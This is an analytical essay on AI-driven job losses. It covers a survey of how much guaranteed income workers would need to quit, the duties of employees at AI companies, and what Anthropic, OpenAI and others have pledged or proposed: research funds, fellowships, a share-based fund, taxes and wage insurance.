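Cash compensation assumes that money can make up for a lost job. In Jacobs's survey of four countries, it could for most workers. When he offered a guaranteed income in return for quitting, with healthcare, pensions and other benefits preserved, just over half accepted 80% of their salary or less, and about three-quarters accepted their full salary or less. But 20% refused even 120%, and this share was similar among people with low incomes (21%) and high incomes (22%).

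Jacobs describes the choice with a simple formula:

T = M + (W − F) / a

T is the guaranteed income at which a worker would be equally happy to stay or quit, and M is her salary. W is the value she gets from working apart from pay, such as purpose and companionship, and F is the value she would get from life without the job. Dividing W − F by a converts it into money. If a teacher earns $50,000 and losing her work would be as bad for her as losing another $15,000 a year, she needs $65,000. A clerk on the same salary who would be glad to have the time might need only $40,000. Since the median worker would accept 80% of her salary, most people seem to be more like the clerk.

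People's reasons for working made some difference. Jacobs also asked people what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, and let them choose several activities.

| What workers mainly value in their job | Refused even 120% of salary | Would seek paid work or start a business | Would volunteer or care for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| The work itself | 23% | 46% | 57% |
| Colleagues and community | 17% | 46% | 51% |
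| Status | 17% | 55% | 45% |
| Pay and benefits | 14% | 39% | 46% |

Some people might have refused because they expected large pay rises. If this were the main reason, we would expect young workers to hold out for the highest offers, but those under 30 accepted the lowest offers on average.

The choices were hypothetical, and someone who accepts an offer to quit has decided that the money is worth more to her than her job, a decision displaced workers don't get to make. Many respondents also planned to look for other paid work, which would be harder to find if AI had taken over much of it.

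The offer was also far more generous than most compensation for losing a job. A worker who loses a $50,000 job at 45 and never works again loses $1 million in pay by 65, not counting inflation or interest. Paying five million people $60,000 a year, roughly the median full-time salary in the US, would cost $300 billion a year. So the finding that three-quarters would accept their full salary is little evidence that they would accept a one-off payment of a few months' wages.

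For the people who would refuse, help finding other worthwhile work may matter more than a larger payment. Philosophers disagree about how much would be lost without work. *Will Life Be Worth Living in a World Without Work?* draws on critics of work for reasons to welcome technological unemployment, but also finds reasons for concern in the debate about what makes life meaningful. A fair scheme would probably let people choose between income and help with a new career, because a payment that frees some people would leave others without a purpose.

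### Do employees have duties of their own?

The argument from foresight also seems to apply to an engineer who expects her company's models to displace millions of people, since she contributes to that harm and profits from it. But she has much less control. Suppose her company is responsible for a fifth of the $25 billion expected loss and has 5,000 employees. An equal share would be $1 million each, which would be absurd to demand from a recruiter or a junior programmer. Responsibility should depend on influence and gain, so an executive who decides when to release a model and owns a large stake in the company owes far more.

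Any employee can be honest about job loss. She shouldn't help reassure the public about jobs if she believes the reassurance is false. She can raise her concerns internally, answer staff surveys frankly and ask her employer to publish the results. Confidentiality agreements may limit what she can say outside the company, but a company that takes its duty to warn seriously shouldn't use them to hide employees' general opinions about employment.

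It is harder to argue that she must resign. If someone equally skilled replaces her, her departure saves no jobs, and the company may lose a person who would have argued for a slower release. But many people can give that reason for staying, and it justifies staying only if she does argue for a slower release. If her forecast comes true, she could also give away part of what she earns from her shares.

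Duties based on belief seem to penalise the employees who think hardest about job losses. An engineer who has never considered the issue may be less troubled than a colleague who worries about it, though both do the same work. The colleague has more reason to act on her beliefs. But the first engineer isn't innocent merely because she hasn't asked, since she has access to the same models and could find out what they may do to other people's jobs.

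## What have AI companies done about the job losses they foresee?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published plans for a labour market disrupted by AI. Anthropic has also committed $350 million to research and a fellowship programme, and in October 2026 it pledged 5% of its shares, worth perhaps $48 billion, to a fund that may help displaced workers. Most of the help the two companies propose would come from governments, and lawmakers would have to vote for it.

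### What Anthropic has paid for

Anthropic started with research. Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact* reports that the company launched its Economic Futures Program in June 2025, shortly after Amodei forecast the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. Anthropic offered outside researchers grants and free use of its models. It also publishes the Economic Index, the source of its usage data and its survey of Claude users.

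In March 2026, Anthropic's economists introduced observed exposure as an early-warning measure. They found "limited evidence" of an effect on joblessness so far, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), and wanted a baseline in place before any large losses began. Because a baseline takes little effort to collect and can't be collected afterwards, this was sensible even if the losses never come.

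The larger commitments came in June and October 2026.

| Date | Commitment | Size | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | Universities, research institutes and nonprofits |
| June 2026 | Claude Corps | $150 million | 1,000 early-career workers and the nonprofits that host them |
| October 2026 | Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares | Not yet decided |

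The research fund will pay for large trials of policies that might help workers. Anthropic says in *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) that it expects most grants to be between $5 million and $30 million, so the money would cover seven to 40 projects. It won't directly fund anything below $1 million, because it found many small grants hard to manage. One idea is a "fire drill", in which a state rapidly expands a promising training programme to see whether it still works with far more people. Other ideas include guaranteed jobs for displaced workers and apprenticeships for professions in which AI has taken over the junior tasks.

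Anthropic's Claude Corps sends people with no more than two years' full-time experience to work at nonprofits for a year, where they help staff use Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic is spending $150 million to embed 1,000 AI fellows inside nonprofits* gives their salary as $85,000 plus benefits. Applicants don't need a degree, and the first 100 were due to start in October 2026. The programme helps the age group that seems to have lost most from AI so far, but it is small. Its 1,000 places equal about three days of job losses to AI at Goldman Sachs's June estimate of 11,000 a month.

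The Public Benefit Fund could be far larger. At the valuation in Gamboa's *Anthropic is worth $965 billion and just hired 1,000 coaches for nonprofits* (2026), 5% of the company is worth about $48 billion. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $965 billion and the value rose by half to about $1.45 trillion, the fund could hold 7% of the company, or about $101 billion.

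This design has an advantage over ordinary insurance, which would fail if AI displaced millions of people at once. A fund made up of an AI company's shares should be worth most if AI becomes very capable and profitable, which is also when displaced workers are most likely to need it.

But workers can't count on the money yet. Shareholders still have to approve the plan, and Anthropic hadn't disclosed the baseline when it announced the fund. It names job disruption as one example of what the fund might address, alongside donations to nonprofits. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, which Anthropic says makes it easier to switch between forms of giving. This also leaves Anthropic in control of the money, whereas the Windfall Clause included ways to pay an outside trust.

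Anthropic has also given a total of $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns on AI policy in general. It says none of the new fund's shares will go toward lobbying or political donations.

### Did Anthropic keep its promise to its own staff?

In December 2025, Anthropic published its engineers' worries about their careers and said it was considering new ways for staff to change roles or retrain. It expected "to share more concrete plans in 2026" and called itself a laboratory for responsible workplace transition.

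*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., October 2026) reported that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. By August, agents directed by employees were working six hours for every hour worked by a person. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports the study's finding that the junior share of technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI.

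These figures don't imply layoffs, because Anthropic was growing fast at the time. The company as a whole tripled in size in a year. Suppose its technical staff also tripled, from 100 to 300. The number of juniors would have doubled from 21 to 42, but it would have reached 63 if their share had stayed the same. The missing 21 jobs would have gone to people who had never worked at Anthropic.

Wallstreetcn reports that Anthropic has begun to build an early-warning system and a way of moving staff between roles. Anthropic's job advert for an *Internal Mobility Program Manager* also describes building a programme for such moves "from the ground up". Anthropic therefore seems to have partly kept its promise, by describing measures that were still at an early stage.

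Moving staff between roles helps an engineer whose work Claude has taken over, but not a graduate who never got an interview. At a growing company, most of the harm is to people who never get hired. According to Wallstreetcn, the study concludes that measures inside a company can't solve the wider shortage of entry-level jobs.

The study also recommends that technology employers give workers shares. Many of Anthropic's own staff already stand to gain from shares, but the recommendation offers little to people whose employers have no valuable shares to give. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) says that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company might well want investors to know that it can produce more with fewer beginners. That is a reason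 to treat the productivity claims with care, but it doesn't explain away the fall in junior hiring, which appears in payroll records.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI published a short paper on industrial policy in April 2026. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* lists the paper's main proposals, including a public wealth fund, higher taxes on the largest capital gains, and taxes on lasting profits from AI and on automated labour. OpenAI also wants employees to have a formal say in how their employers use AI. If job losses passed a set threshold, cash assistance, training vouchers and more flexible unemployment benefits would begin automatically, then end when conditions improved.

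The company also suggested that employers and unions test a 32-hour week at full pay. Suppose a firm has 100 people working 40 hours each, and AI cuts the work from 4,000 hours a week to 3,200. The firm could dismiss 20 people or give everyone an extra day off each week. Dismissing people cuts the wage bill by a fifth, while the shorter week leaves it unchanged, so few firms would choose the shorter week without a union, a subsidy or a law to push them.

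OpenAI put much less money into these ideas than Anthropic put into its own. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using the company's models, and it announces a workshop in Washington. By June the company had received more than 400 responses and was still choosing whom to fund. Its largest cash grant would be a tenth the size of the smallest project that Anthropic's research fund will support directly.

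Google DeepMind has also supported labour research, including the four-country survey in which Jacobs asked workers how much guaranteed income they would need to quit. Governments could use those answers to design a basic income. Microsoft has studied which tasks its own developers want to keep, which could help it design tools that leave those tasks to people. These studies don't commit either company to helping displaced workers, but they are too small a sample of either company's work to show how much it does about jobs overall.

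### Benefits that grow with unemployment

Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals for the US to the unemployment rate. At about 5% unemployment, the government would prepare, for example by paying for training and making it easier to enter licensed occupations. At about 10%, it would extend unemployment benefits and support people who had used them up or never found a first job. If unemployment rose above its historical peaks, the country might need new taxes and a basic income.

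Unemployment is a slow trigger because it can stay low while young people struggle to find a first job. Anthropic recognises this and wants governments to watch wages, labour force participation and labour's share of national income too.

Extended unemployment benefits have the best record of the proposals for a severe shock. Anthropic cites studies of the recession that began in 2007 and of the pandemic, which found that longer benefits helped families keep spending and did little to discourage people from looking for work. But during the pandemic, many states took months to set up emergency payments and paid out billions of dollars improperly. Both recessions were also temporary, and many of the lost jobs came back. If AI permanently takes over a clerk's job, she will need another occupation, and longer benefits would give her time to find one.

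Anthropic also supports regulating the pace of displacement if unemployment reaches about 10%. It argues that the rules must cover every company, because a company that slowed down alone would lose its customers to the others. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reached a similar conclusion about firms that automate.

### Wage insurance, training and tax credits

Wage insurance tops up the pay of displaced workers who accept a worse-paid job. Suppose a clerk who earned $50,000 a year finds work at $35,000, and the government pays her half the difference for a year, or $7,500. If she would otherwise draw $400 a week in unemployment benefit, and she pays a fifth of her new wages in tax, the government gains about $535 for each week sooner she returns to work. The scheme would then pay for itself if it brought people back to work 14 weeks sooner on average.

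According to Anthropic, American evidence suggests that wage insurance can pay for itself by reducing benefit payments and raising tax receipts, but studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. The scheme also depends on there being other jobs to take, so it would help less if AI displaced people from nearly all occupations than if it displaced them from only a few.

Anthropic describes the evidence on government retraining as mixed. Online systems that recommend jobs had only modest effects on whether people found work. Shorter programmes did better when they trained people for particular employers and industries, and some raised participants' incomes significantly, perhaps because employers had already promised to consider hiring the graduates. Anthropic's collection of outside ideas includes a Workforce Training Grant, proposed by the think tank American Compass, which would use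 public money to fund such training.

Tax credits for employers who keep and redeploy their staff have a different weakness. The government also pays for workers who would have kept their jobs anyway. Suppose a firm would dismiss ten of its 100 employees, but a credit of $5,000 per employee persuades it to keep everyone. The credit costs $500,000, or $50,000 per job saved, which may be as much as the job pays. Anthropic also warns that such credits could invite fraud and keep unproductive firms alive.

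### Who would pay?

A tax on AI use could be charged on revenue, computing power or tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The tax Amodei has suggested, about 3% of revenue, would raise little for each job lost. If an employer pays $5,000 a year for AI to do the work of a clerk who earned $50,000, the tax brings in $150 a year. The rate would have to be many times higher to replace much of the clerk's pay, and AI companies would pass at least some of the cost on to their customers. Anthropic acknowledges that we lack evidence on who would ultimately bear such taxes and has offered to fund research on the question.

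A tax on tokens would depend heavily on how much text a task requires, which has little to do with whether anyone loses a job. Anthropic (2026) found that conversations about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and that a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many. Conversations about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many as those about statistical assistants' tasks, though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. The tax would also fall on a nurse who uses AI to learn about a new drug. The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose would fall only on replacing workers, but tax inspectors would have to work out when that had happened.

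Anthropic and OpenAI both suggest higher taxes on capital gains because governments may need some new tax if wages shrink relative to profits. For example, if governments tax wages at 30% and profits at 15%, they lose $150 billion in revenue when $1 trillion of income moves from workers to shareholders, just as more people need support. Amodei has proposed using higher capital gains taxes or taxes on "relevant companies" to pay for a basic income.

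A public wealth fund would hold shares for everyone and pay the returns to citizens. OpenAI leaves open how to finance its version, according to The Decoder, but The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies would contribute part of the initial money. A fund that buys shares at the market price costs AI companies nothing and gives them another investor, but one that receives shares free takes wealth from existing shareholders.

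Senator Bernie Sanders has asked AI companies for a more costly commitment, a fund built from their own stock. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact*, reports that Altman met him to discuss the plan. President Trump also said in June that he would meet AI executives to talk about "giving back" to the public. Neither conversation obliges a company to hand over any shares.

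Anthropic would start with individual accounts instead. The US government already puts money into investment accounts for newborns, and Anthropic wants to extend them to adults, beginning with young people entering work and people in occupations exposed to AI. It would also let the accounts hold AI companies' shares. But at a return of 7% a year, $1,000 grows to about $3,400 in 18 years and only about $1,225 in three, so the accounts would do little for a 45-year-old bookkeeper who loses her job in 2029. Anthropic acknowledges this and proposes the accounts as an addition to income support.

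### Reporting job losses

Anthropic wants a law requiring AI companies, including itself, and firms that use AI to report how they deploy it and what happens to their workforce. It also wants a small government unit to analyse the reports. This would cost little compared with income support and would replace some of the guesswork in current estimates.

The number of job cuts that employers blame on AI varies erratically from month to month, which shows that their explanations for layoffs are unreliable. Anthropic sensibly emphasises directly observable measures, such as how intensively a firm uses AI and how much its workers produce. Combining such data with payroll records would show whether firms began cutting jobs before or after they adopted AI.

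A reporting law would work only if firms obeyed it. In discussing tax credits, Anthropic says employers don't always comply with such rules, citing a 2003 government audit of the US law on advance notice of mass layoffs. A law limited to layoffs would also miss firms that stop hiring junior staff, as Anthropic has partly done.

### How the sums compare with the forecasts

Anthropic's staff expect much more of AI than the public does. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a company survey in which 1,334 employees thought on average that AI would be able to do 75% of their work by 2030, while 10,980 US adults put the share of their own work at 28%. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their work also expected higher unemployment. The two groups do different jobs, so part of the gap may reflect a real difference in how much of their work AI will be able to do.

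At 10% unemployment, the lower figure in Amodei's forecast, about 10 million more Americans would be unemployed than in November 2026. The table divides each commitment by that 10 million. The tax row applies a 3% rate to Anthropic's annual revenue, assuming four quarters at the $16.8 billion that *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund* (Liu, 2026) reports for the third quarter.

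| Source of money | Total | Per extra unemployed person |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Corps | $150 million | $15 |
| Economic Futures Research Fund | $200 million | $20 |
| 3% tax on Anthropic's revenue for a year | $2 billion | $200 |
| 5% of Anthropic's shares, spent once | $48 billion | $4,800 |
| Half of a $50,000 salary for a year | $250 billion | $25,000 |

Even if Anthropic sold all the pledged shares at June's valuation and spent everything on these workers, the money would replace half their pay for only about ten weeks. No single company could reasonably owe the whole sum, but Anthropic's $350 million for research and fellowships is about two days of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. That is very little for a company whose chief executive thinks such losses are a serious possibility.

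Dividing a research budget by the number of unemployed people is somewhat unfair, because the fund isn't meant to pay them. If governments spend $250 billion a year on displaced workers, a finding that makes this spending 0.1% more effective is worth $250 million a year, which is more than the research fund. But the results have to arrive in time, and a large trial can take several years, while Amodei's original forecast runs to May 2030. Anthropic is therefore asking researchers to publish what they learn along the way.

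### Prudence or public relations?

Anthropic's defenders can point out that it committed this money while unemployment was low and its economists had found little sign of harm. Nobody knows whether displaced workers will need six months of help or a permanent income, so it makes sense to test policies before spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. Anthropic has also called for measures that would cost it money, saying it is "ready and willing to pay our fair share" and that voluntary action can't replace rules that hold every company to the same standard.

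A sceptic would answer that a company pays nothing for a tax proposal until a legislature adopts it. Anthropic is also least specific about the worst case, unemployment above historical peaks, for which it lists taxes and payments worth studying but says it isn't yet ready to advocate specific ones. The upper end of Amodei's forecast, 20%, would be higher than any US unemployment rate since the Second World War. OpenAI has met similar doubts, with critics calling its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to Fortune (2026).

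Some of the spending also serves the companies' commercial interests. Claude Corps will teach more than 400 nonprofits to use Anthropic's product, and a critic quoted by Gamboa objected that "the fox can't guard the henhouse". Anthropic announced the share pledge shortly before a planned stock market listing. Lise Buyer, who advises companies on listings, told Liu that the timing was a necessary part of preparing for one and "beneficial from an image perspective". The pledge can still help workers, and if Anthropic really gives away $48 billion, it would be spending far more than good publicity requires.

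The research and fellowships are weak evidence of good faith, because a company that cared only about its reputation might well have paid for them too. The share pledge will be much stronger evidence if shareholders approve it, the company publishes the baseline, and the fund starts paying for things that don't also help sell Claude. Support for a specific tax bill would be stronger still, especially if Anthropic or OpenAI kept supporting it once it looked likely to pass.

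In late 2025, Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how people develop and use AI, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for harm among their top three choices, more than chose any other option.

Liability would be hard to apply to lost jobs. A clerk who lost her job would have to show that a particular model led to her dismissal, although her employer made the decision and may have had other reasons. The government could instead tax AI companies and use the money to support her without anyone proving whose model replaced her.
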